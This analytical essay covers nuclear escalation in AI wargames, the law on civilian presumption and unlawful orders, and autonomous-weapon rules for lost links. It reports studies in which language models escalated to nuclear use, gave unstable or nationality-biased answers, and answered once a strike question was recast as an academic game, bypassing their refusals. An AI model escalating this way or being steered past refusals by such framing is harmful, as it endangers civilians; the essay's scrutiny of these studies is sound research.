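The main weakness of the design is that the scoring rewarded escalation, so a model that escalated may simply have been playing well. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a side with enough territory won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but a victory won with nuclear weapons still counted.

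The simulated accidents also affected the results. In 5% to 15% of nuclear-level actions, the program replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps higher. A game with ten such actions would have between a 40% and an 80% chance of at least one accident. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose an action short of all-out war and an accident turned it into all-out war. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions this part of the design and the resulting headlines. Accidents are worth simulating because real crises include them, but the designer chose the accident rate, so it can't show how common accidents would be.

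League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a similar game and got very different results. Their AI players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and at first set their own goals. Two nuclear powers in a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one of them received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the objective drives escalation more than any disposition in the model, but accept that a few runs of each game cannot prove it.

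The rival explanation is that the models' behaviour comes from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with relatively little on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts seldom reach the training data. Panda and Reddie add that games between AI models show how models behave, not how human leaders would. Both explanations could be true, since a model trained mostly on texts about winning might behave worst when told to win.

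The largest test so far produced less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight AI models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers. They recommended either threatening or using them in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

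Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% exists because the 2% is a share of answers and the 95% is a share of whole games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The remaining gap is large and could come from the scoring, the deadlines or the way a long crisis builds up.

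More worryingly, the answers were unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and the model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who consulted such a model twice could get two very different recommendations. This inconsistency is an argument for fixed rules, just as disagreement between officers is. No human experts answered the same questions, so it is unknown how the models compare with people. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since the most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

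Details that seem irrelevant can also change a model's answers. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a conflict where only their side had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language of the prompt. Some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike but answered when Touchent presented the choice as a move in an academic game, which makes such refusals a weak safeguard.

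Fitoussi (2026) found a similar problem in an informal test of newer models, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of its own country's civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It chose to strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. This was one writer's small test of an artificial dilemma, so it is weak evidence about AI models in general. A fixed rule, however, could exclude nationality from the decision.

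Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists. Simulations could also influence those strategists. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026), Matlin argues that no wargame run with language models should inform military plans unless someone has made an auditable case that it is safe to rely on. That is a sensible demand, because the results above changed so much with the design, and because a model's errors become facts within the game when it both plays the countries and decides what happens to them.

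### Which tasks suit rules, people and machines

The evidence for fixed rules is strongest where the same question comes up often and someone can later check the answer. Interpreting a missing identification friend or foe (IFF) reply meets both conditions. A ship's system could log every query to a known friendly aircraft, calculate how often such aircraft fail to reply, and alert the crew when failures are so common that a missing reply is no longer useful evidence.

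A machine classifier is in effect a formula with many more inputs, so the same evidence supports using one to sort aircraft or compare satellite images, as long as its designers have enough examples that resemble the cases it will be used on. The Patriot's loose criteria for anti-radiation missiles show how a system can misidentify aircraft when its criteria fit real traffic poorly.

People are most useful when they have information that the rule or the machine lacks. Experts see too many cases as exceptions, so giving them discretion is safest where a mistaken exception does little harm. That favours letting a submarine captain hold fire when he doubts an order, but not letting an air-defence operator make exceptions to a rule against firing on civil traffic.

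Several of the most important decisions have no public test. No published experiment has sent trained submarine officers a false order with valid codes to see whether they would question it. No one has published how often targeting staff, working at the pace of a real campaign, approve a wrong target that their own software recommends. The effect of an AI adviser on a human leader in a nuclear crisis is unknown, because the studies above tested models alone or people identifying aircraft. Jensen and colleagues call for research on people and models working together, which could show whether a leader would resist an adviser that gives inconsistent answers or follow whichever answer came first.

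## What does the law require when the target or the order is in doubt?

When people must decide with poor information whether to fire, the law sets a default for each kind of doubt. They must treat a target as civilian if they doubt that it is military, but military courts generally expect them to obey an order even if they doubt that it is lawful. A crew with a nuclear launch order is subject to both defaults, and the first favors holding fire while the second favors launching.

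### The presumption of civilian status

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds more than 170 states, though not the United States. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". *Civilian person*, a definition by the International Committee of the Red Cross, puts the rule in almost the same words. Article 52 covers objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using one for military action, they must presume that it isn't.

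Article 57 adds a duty to take precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. Just Security, an online law journal, describes the duty to verify as one of two rules for the fog of war. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, so a planner who has a day must do more to check the target than a gunner who has a minute.

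These articles mainly protect people and objects on land. For fighting at sea or in the air, the Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians but otherwise leaves older rules in place. An airliner is still protected, but Articles 50 and 52 do not require a ship's captain to presume that an unidentified radar contact is one.

The presumption also applies only if someone has a doubt. The crew of the Vincennes told their captain the airliner was an F-14, and the people who approved the strike on the school in Minab had a database entry listing it as a military site. The duty to verify matters more in such cases, because it applies even to people who feel sure. At Minab, checking the old entry was almost certainly feasible. Whether anyone broke the law depends on what each person knew and checked, which the government has not published.

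### The American reversal of 2023

When the US Defense Department first issued its Law of War Manual in 2015, it denied that any legal presumption of civilian status existed. The manual ruled out attacks on "merely hypothetical or speculative" grounds, but warned that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage enemy fighters to hide among civilians.

In July 2023 the Department of Defense changed its position. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Under the new text, commanders may still attack when they have "some doubt", as long as they act in good faith, take feasible steps to verify the target and try to reduce the risk to civilians.

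Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, welcomed the change in his article *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), part of a series on the West Point law blog Articles of War. Two other law professors, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, criticized it in the same series. They pointed out that the Protocol's rule applies only in cases of doubt, whereas the new American presumption is a starting point for every attack. They also asked whether soldiers may aim a weapon or measure the range before they have overcome the presumption, and whether a commander can settle the question for a whole unit.

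Another contributor to Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* wrote that every military lawyer they had consulted disliked the change, because a lawyer would now have to tell a commander to presume that a target was civilian without being able to say how much certainty would overcome the presumption. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, Voss (2023) also thought the update created confusion about how to apply it.

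The old and new texts differ less than this dispute suggests. Neither allows an attack on pure speculation or requires certainty. They differ most over a person about whom the attacker knows nothing. The 2023 manual clearly protects that person because it requires the attacker to have some information indicating a military target. This is a worthwhile improvement, but it gives little help to an officer with conflicting evidence.

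### How much doubt is too much?

No treaty sets a numerical threshold for how certain an attacker must be that a target is military. Britain applies the Protocol's rule only where there is "substantial doubt". An American rules card in Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was military, while US policy for some counterterrorism strikes has required "near certainty". Norway's military manual tells attackers to weigh any remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Articles of War, 2025), a survey of these positions, found general agreement that some form of the rule binds all states and that attackers don't need to be absolutely certain, but found little else settled.

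Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the law of targeting* that no single threshold of certainty applies to every attack. In their view, an attacker may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable, and must accept less when a mistake would do more harm to civilians. This is very close to the firing threshold, where the required probability depends on how bad each error would be.

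In an invented example of that reasoning, wrongly bombing a family's house counts as a loss of 10 and letting an ordinary fighter escape counts as a loss of 2. The attacker then needs a probability above 10/12, or 0.83, that the house contains the fighter and not the family. If the suspect is a commander about to order a massacre, and letting him escape counts as a loss of 20, the threshold falls to 10/30, or 0.33, so the attacker could bomb a house that was more likely to contain a family than the commander.

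That can hardly be called a presumption of civilian status. The philosopher and lawyer Adil Haque would require attackers to reasonably believe that the target is a combatant, and only then to ask whether the gains are large enough. *Deontological Distinction in War* restates his test as a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the target must be more likely military than not. Either version would rule out the second attack. Schmitt also thinks attackers must conclude that the target is military, which implies some minimum probability, but he doesn't say what it is. A minimum of one half, with a higher requirement when more civilians are at risk, would fit both the presumption and the practice of armed forces better than a scale with no minimum.

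Experts also disagree about civilians who may be taking part in the fighting. Schmitt has argued that attackers who are unsure whether a civilian is taking part could presume that he is, partly because this would encourage civilians to stay away. Nils Melzer, who defends the Red Cross's more protective view, replies that people often raise doubts merely by where they are, such as by approaching a checkpoint. His objection is persuasive in the case of civilians who cannot avoid the fighting, such as a driver whose only way home passes the checkpoint.

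### Judging a commander without hindsight

Courts assess a decision on the information available at the time. The best-known precedent concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through the Finnmark region of northern Norway in late 1944. He had the region burned and its inhabitants forced out because, he said, Soviet troops were about to pursue him, but they never came. *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making*, published by Articles of War, recounts that American judges at Nuremberg considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They decided that his conclusion might have been faulty but was not criminal, though they convicted him of other crimes.

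The Rendulic standard, as lawyers call it, is fair to officers who have to act before the facts are clear. Without it, a court could convict a captain for not knowing something that investigators took months to discover. But an officer can easily claim afterwards to have believed in a threat. Historians and lawyers who have re-examined the case using newly found documents seriously doubt that Rendulic thought the destruction was necessary, and they criticise the judges for not examining relevant facts.

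An honest belief that a person is a combatant is not enough to justify an attack. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person when it is "not reasonable to believe", on the information available, that the person is a combatant. Available information should include whatever a feasible check would have revealed, because otherwise an officer could reduce his legal risk by not checking.

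### What rules of engagement add

The law sets an outer limit on force, and governments use rules of engagement to decide how much of the permitted force their troops may use. US standing rules allow troops to open fire on two main grounds. If senior authorities have declared an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members once they have identified them. Otherwise, troops may defend themselves against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against them. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, which does not have to be immediate.

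Self-defence depends on what a person or aircraft is doing, so a crew may fire without identifying the target. That is sensible when an unknown aircraft is starting an attack, but it also lets a crew rely on ambiguous behaviour instead of identification. The crew of the Vincennes interpreted an airliner's approach and silence as signs of hostile intent.

Rules of engagement can also be much stricter than the law. The usual example is the "near certainty" policy, which applied away from active war zones, although Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues that the law itself may require almost as much certainty in those situations.

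A government can tighten or loosen such restrictions quickly. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. The Pentagon also cut its civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that by August the Pentagon might have been ready to restore part of the civilian-protection programme.

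This may change which precautions are feasible, but not the duty to take them. Under the 2023 manual, whether a targeting decision was reasonable depends partly on the "time and resources reasonably available." An officer with fewer analysts can therefore do less checking and still act lawfully, but the government that removed the analysts has a much weaker excuse for the reduced checking.

### When the order itself may be unlawful

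US service members must obey lawful orders and can face a court-martial if they refuse. Courts infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so someone who disobeys risks being wrong. The inference does not cover a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to commit an obvious crime. A defendant also cannot plead that he was following orders if he knew they were unlawful or if a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. William Calley, an Army lieutenant who took part in the killing of hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, raised that defence unsuccessfully.

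A soldier at My Lai could see that the people in front of him were unarmed, but a launch crew sees a coded message that gives no reasons and does not describe who will die. The US government holds that nuclear weapons are not unlawful in themselves, so the crew cannot infer from the weapon alone that the strike would be a crime. Whether a strike is lawful may depend on the target, the expected civilian deaths and what the enemy has just done, and the crew can learn little or nothing about these by checking the message.

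The crew's ignorance largely protects it from punishment, because an ordinary person with the same information would not know that the order was unlawful. The same ignorance makes the crew a very weak safeguard against such an order. The presumption that people are civilians does not strengthen that safeguard, since the crew does not choose the target and may not know what it is.

### Major Hering's question

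Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles in 1973, during President Richard Nixon's Watergate scandal. After class, he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* reports that Hering had assumed checks would stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

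The Air Force removed Hering from missile duty. An inquiry board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. The Air Force maintained that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was legitimate in the sense he meant. Hering answered that he did need to know, because he was a human being. He lost his career and later drove trucks. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) treats his question as having no good answer.

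The Air Force had a reasonable argument for not letting Hering act on his doubts. A missile officer underground cannot assess the president's state of mind, and if each officer launched only when personally satisfied, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would be launched at all. But Hering was asking only whether anyone higher up would check, not for a veto, and the Air Force could have explained the checks if they were adequate. Punishing him for asking also discouraged other officers from pointing out weaknesses in the system.

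### The Senate hearing of 2017

In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, wrote in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (Kehler, 2017) that service members must follow legal orders and "question (and ultimately refuse)" illegal ones. But he placed the decision about an order's legality well above the launch crews, who had to have "complete confidence" that others had enforced the highest legal standards at every step. Brian McKeon, a former senior Pentagon official, agreed that the system was meant to leave that decision to the most senior generals and the defense secretary rather than a 23-year-old lieutenant.

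Senators then asked what a general would do. Kehler said he would refuse an order for a nuclear first strike if it failed the legal test of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If he had doubts, he would say that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. Asked what would happen next, he admitted he didn't know exactly. McKeon thought the president could tell the defense secretary to order the general to comply, and could replace either of them if they refused. He thought the country would then be in a constitutional crisis.

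Kehler's main reassurance was that lawyers had already reviewed the prepared strike options. Senator Todd Young objected that considering legal questions beforehand is not the same as reaching a firm legal conclusion. He was right, because a plan's lawfulness can change with the circumstances. A strike that would be a proportionate response to a nuclear attack might be grossly excessive after a border clash. Kehler could not describe from memory the precise legal standard for judging proportionality.

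Peter Feaver, who also testified, distinguished between the military waking the president to report an attack and the president waking the military to demand one. In the first case time is short, and he expected the system to carry out the president's decision. In the second, the president would need the cooperation of many people, who would ask questions. The distinction is useful, but the questions are a safeguard only if the president has to go through those people. A general's objection may come too late, because by Bruce Blair's account the Pentagon's command centre can send a launch order straight to the crews within minutes.

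Senator Marco Rubio worried about the opposite danger, that "bunker lawyers" throughout the chain of command would disobey any order they disliked. A duty to refuse works best where people have the information to recognise an unlawful order and the time to challenge it, which for nuclear weapons means the president's senior advisers. Congress could strengthen that check by requiring a second official to confirm that a first strike is legal before anyone sends the message. The witnesses were wary of this, partly because it might conflict with the president's constitutional powers.

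### Can a machine apply the doubt rule?

A machine is well suited to the presumption of civilian status in one respect, because programmers can make holding fire the default and let the weapon attack only when the estimated probability that the target is military passes a set threshold. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot could be more cautious than a soldier because it does not need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching driver is armed may die, whereas an army can accept the loss of a robot. The robot would also apply the same threshold to every decision.

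But the law sets no numerical threshold to program into a weapon. What is reasonable depends on the value of the target, the civilians at risk and the chance to learn more, so someone has to choose a threshold that reflects all three before knowing the circumstances. The weapon's estimate may also be wrong even when it indicates little doubt. As with the Patriot batteries, even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms where most of the traffic is harmless. Unless someone adjusts the software for how much the traffic differs from that in its trials, it will report just as much confidence on a city road as it did on the test range.

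The legal duties fall on people. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a weapon does neither in the legal sense. The commander who sends the weapon must have good grounds to expect that it will tell military from civilian targets at that place and time. Tests can provide those grounds for a ship's gun firing at fast objects far from any air route. They are much harder to establish for a weapon that searches a town, where its sensors may be unable to detect a decisive fact, such as a school's recent move into a former barracks.

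## What must an autonomous weapon do when it loses its link to the operator?

Before a commander sends out an autonomous weapon, somebody has to decide what it will do if it loses contact. The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The rewrite dropped the explicit rule for lost communications, but a weapon's behaviour after losing its link still affects which reviews it has to pass.

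### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator supervises it and can override it.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The group must be a particular one, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a certain model. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text. The original did not define "specific target group", so a developer could have argued that a drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model was only semi-autonomous. The new definition rules out that argument.

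The directive requires designers of both kinds of weapon to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Horowitz stresses that it doesn't require a human in the loop, and that his office left those words out on purpose. He thinks a commander's decision beforehand can be enough, even for a future drone sent to hunt enemy bombers in an active war zone. The drone would identify the bombers and fire at them by itself, and the commander who sent it would be accountable.

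Horowitz concedes that an autonomous tank would be a much harder case because it could meet so many different situations and targets. He expects autonomy to work best where the battlefield is "cleaner". The same wording can therefore permit very different amounts of human involvement, which makes the policy flexible but also makes it hard to show that a weapon has violated it.

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon's method of choosing targets takes account of the risk to everything else nearby, that testing is realistic and covers enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The directive exempts four groups from this review:

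- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The supervised weapons are allowed to select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, although an aircraft or boat may well have people on board. The directive also excludes mines, which have always worked without a link to an operator.

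In urgent cases, the deputy defense secretary can waive the review. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. One explanation is that the exemptions covered everything the armed forces wanted. Another, which fits Horowitz's account, is that developers avoided autonomous weapons because many people in the Pentagon wrongly believed the directive banned them.

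### How the rule on lost communications changed

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, ships and aircraft. Designers had to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" such a weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

The rule still allowed a drone that had lost contact to continue towards its selected target, and it did not cover weapons that senior officials had approved as autonomous. Developers could also ask those officials to approve a semi-autonomous weapon that did not follow the rule.

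The 2023 directive drops that sentence and relies on its definitions. A drone programmed to look for new targets whenever it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so it normally needs the senior review. The change therefore makes little practical difference if everyone applies the definitions properly. But the old rule required every designer of an armed drone to address lost communications, while designers now have to work out how the directive treats them from two definitions and an exemption.

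The closest thing to a current rule on lost links requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A weapon that has lost its link can't obtain that input, so it must stop when it reaches those limits, but losing the link does not in itself require it to stop sooner.

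| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon loses its link | Explicit ban on engaging new targets | No explicit rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and area |
| What testing must do | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised defence without senior review | Crewed ships, vehicles and bases | Uncrewed vehicles and vessels as well |
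| Who can request a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version already listed degraded communications among the causes of failure. The 2023 version adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". That wording counts against a general rule that weapons should abort whenever they lose contact.

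### Limits of time and area

Scharre reads the new limits as barring the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. But the directive gives no figures. A commander might allow ten minutes over one hilltop or several days over a large stretch of sea, and either could satisfy the directive if the weapon's design and testing supported it.

The size of the area matters because a larger area usually contains more things to misidentify. Suppose a drone's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an enemy launcher. If it searches an area with 50 civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one false match is about 5%. In an area with 2,000, it is about 86%, with exactly the same software. (This assumes that the mistakes are independent.)

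A village that was empty at noon may be full of returning families by evening, and a weapon without a link cannot receive that update. Limits on where and how long the weapon may operate therefore partly replace a supervisor, but only if the commander knows the area well when setting them.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that orders another revision of the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also reverses several Biden administration oversight requirements. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum as saying the revision should "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and says it was due within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear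 to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one.

Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against any revision of the directive that would shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. His letter names the two features of the current policy that matter most for a weapon out of contact: its limits on where the weapon can be used and its provision for stopping it. Earlier, in March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently removed the requirement for human judgement, though the directive still contained it. Some senators want to write parts of the directive into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

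A revision could restore the 2012 sentence, which would change little because the definitions already imply most of it. It could also remove the senior review for weapons that search for new targets after losing contact. That would be a much bigger change, since the review is now the main check on them.

### Five things a drone could do

Suppose an operator has selected an enemy armoured vehicle and sent a small attack drone towards it at 100 kilometres an hour. Two minutes before impact, when the drone is about 3.3 kilometres away, jamming cuts the link. The drone's designers could have programmed it to respond in any of five ways.

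If the drone **aborts**, it disarms its warhead and lands or crashes. It will not attack the wrong vehicle, but the enemy vehicle survives and the drone is lost.

A drone that loses its link can fly back until it regains contact or reaches its launch point. The operator may be able to use it again, though the target may have gone by then. The drone needs enough battery for the journey and a way to navigate if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation. It could also lead an enemy observer to the operator, and soldiers would have to recover an armed drone safely.

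**Wait.** The drone circles in case the link comes back. If its battery will last five more minutes and the target is two minutes away, it can circle for at most three. An enemy could shoot it down during that time. Waiting also only postpones the choice among the other four options, because the designers still need a rule for when the time runs out.

One option is for the drone to attack the target already chosen. It flies on and uses its camera to find the vehicle. At 30 kilometres an hour, the vehicle could travel a kilometre in two minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about three square kilometres. The software may find a similar vehicle there and mistake it for the target. The operator also cannot call off the attack if the crew surrenders or he changes his mind.

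**Choose a new target.** The drone searches the area and attacks whatever its software classifies as an enemy vehicle. This gives it the best chance of hitting something, but no person has looked at the target.

The first three choices keep the drone semi-autonomous under the directive. So does attacking the selected vehicle, as long as the procedures for using the drone make it likely that its camera will find only that vehicle. The directive applies the same test to homing missiles that lock on after launch. Choosing a new target makes the drone an autonomous weapon.

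We can extend the firing threshold from the earlier examples to all five choices. Here, the enemy vehicle's escape counts as a loss of 1, and a strike on a civilian or friendly vehicle counts as a loss of 20 in total. The figures below are invented. They ignore the price of the drone and assume the operator makes no mistakes once the link returns.

| Choice | Enemy vehicle destroyed | Nothing hit | Wrong vehicle hit | Expected loss |
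|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Return | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Wait, then abort | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Attack the chosen target | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.68 |
| Choose a new target | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2.10 |

Waiting is slightly better than attacking the chosen target, but a small change in the figures would reverse that order. Choosing a new target destroys the most enemy vehicles but is by far the worst option, because it has a 10% chance of hitting the wrong one. With these losses, attacking is better than aborting only if the drone makes more than 19 correct hits for every wrong one.

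The ranking depends on the situation. If the vehicle is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, and its escape counts as a loss of 10 instead of 1, the expected loss is about 3.4 for attacking and 6 for waiting. Hitting some other enemy vehicle would not save the town. But if the original target is on a busy road and the chance of hitting the wrong vehicle rises from 2% to 10%, attacking becomes much worse than aborting.

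No single default is right for every flight. The commander could choose a response just before launch better than a designer who builds in one for all flights, because the commander will know whether the road is busy and what the target could do if it escapes.

### What jamming did to drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides have had to deal with lost links thousands of times. A pilot steers a small attack drone by video from its camera, and the radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low enough for hills and buildings to block the signal and is close to any jammer on the target.

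Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. The failure rate varied with the part of the front and the pilot's skill, and jamming was only one of the causes.

One option is for the drone to finish the attack using onboard terminal guidance. The pilot marks the target on the video while the link still works, and software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the link is jammed in the final seconds. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation of this kind had raised success rates from between 10% and 20% to around 70% or 80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones needed per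 hit from almost seven to fewer than two.

These figures are well over a year old, in a war where equipment changes every few months. They are also field estimates, not results from controlled trials. Skilled units may have received the better drones first, which would make the software look more effective than it is, and developers have an interest in high numbers. Even so, an improvement this large would be hard to explain by these biases alone. More seriously, a success rate does not measure how often a drone struck something its pilot had not chosen.

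Terminal guidance is the fourth of the five choices. A person picks the target and the software finishes the attack, as in many guided missiles. The 2012 rule on lost communications would have allowed this. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence for letting a drone complete an attack that a person has begun, but much weaker evidence for letting a drone find its own targets, although people often cite the war for both.

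Tracking software does not help much if the link fails two minutes before impact. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and the software can follow the target, which is already in the camera's view. Two minutes before impact, the drone is more than three kilometres away, and a cheap camera may not show the vehicle at all. To continue the attack from that distance, the drone needs navigation that works without satellites and software that can find the target again, which brings it closer to searching by itself.

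Both armies also use some drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands and is immune to radio jamming, so the pilot stays in control. The cable limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag or break, so it would not suit a fast aircraft or a ship. Where a cable is practical, though, a drone can keep working under jamming without being autonomous.

### Automatic defence and command by negation at sea

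The US Navy has used automatic weapons for decades, mostly to defend crewed ships. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes how crews set up the Aegis combat system in advance with "doctrine statements", rules for which kinds of track it may engage and how much human approval it needs. In its most automatic mode, Aegis fires at any track that meets the criteria unless someone intervenes, and a sailor can stop the missiles from launching by turning a switch.

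An enemy can't jam the link between that sailor and the switch, since both are on the ship. This is a good reason to treat ship defence more leniently than other autonomous weapons, and the 2012 directive did so. It exempted supervised weapons only when they defended crewed bases and platforms. According to Scharre, this kept people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version removed that condition, so an exempt weapon can now be somewhere its operator can reach only through a network.

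The Navy has also long used "command by negation" to deal with lost communications between people. The admiral in charge of a group of ships delegates air defence, submarine hunting and other tasks to subordinate commanders, who act on their own authority and report what they are doing. The admiral steps in only to veto an action. This suits fast fighting and periods when ships keep radio silence to avoid detection.

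If the admiral's radio fails, the subordinates carry on. They treat silence as consent, the reverse of the rule for nuclear weapons on submarines. The risk is acceptable because the subordinates are experienced officers who know the plan and the rules of engagement. They also know when they have lost contact, and they can become more cautious if the situation no longer resembles the one the admiral described.

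A weapon with a human on the loop applies the same principle to software, which fires unless someone stops it. Software is less suited to this than a person is, because it cannot recognise that the plan no longer makes sense. A drone can detect that it has lost its link, but it will be more cautious only if its designers have programmed it to be. A veto can also come too late even when the radios work, as the ceasefire order did when the Gettysburg fired on American jets.

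### Uncrewed vessels

The US Navy is now buying ships with no crew aboard to work the controls. In September, Ceder (2026) reported in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* that three companies would build 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for about $40 million each. A month later, Seck (2026) reported the first deployment of one of the Navy's drone boats in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*. Defense One (2026) reported that the Navy's long-term plan includes hundreds of uncrewed surface vessels.

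A summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the May 2026 draft of the annual defence bill, describes a requirement for the Navy to ensure that its uncrewed surface vessels can operate autonomously while communications, positioning, navigation and timing are "degraded or unavailable". Defense One reports that the Navy would have to certify this for the drone boats it buys. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill's later text of 8 December, still has a section on "operational autonomy requirements" for these vessels.

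The summary refers to operation but does not mention weapons. A vessel that avoided collisions, continued its patrol and went home on schedule would seem to meet the requirement even if it could not fire a weapon. Another section of the May draft would require the Navy to certify, before accepting an uncrewed vessel, that it has worked out how to operate and employ the vessel. That would be a sensible place to settle what the vessel's weapons do when the link fails.

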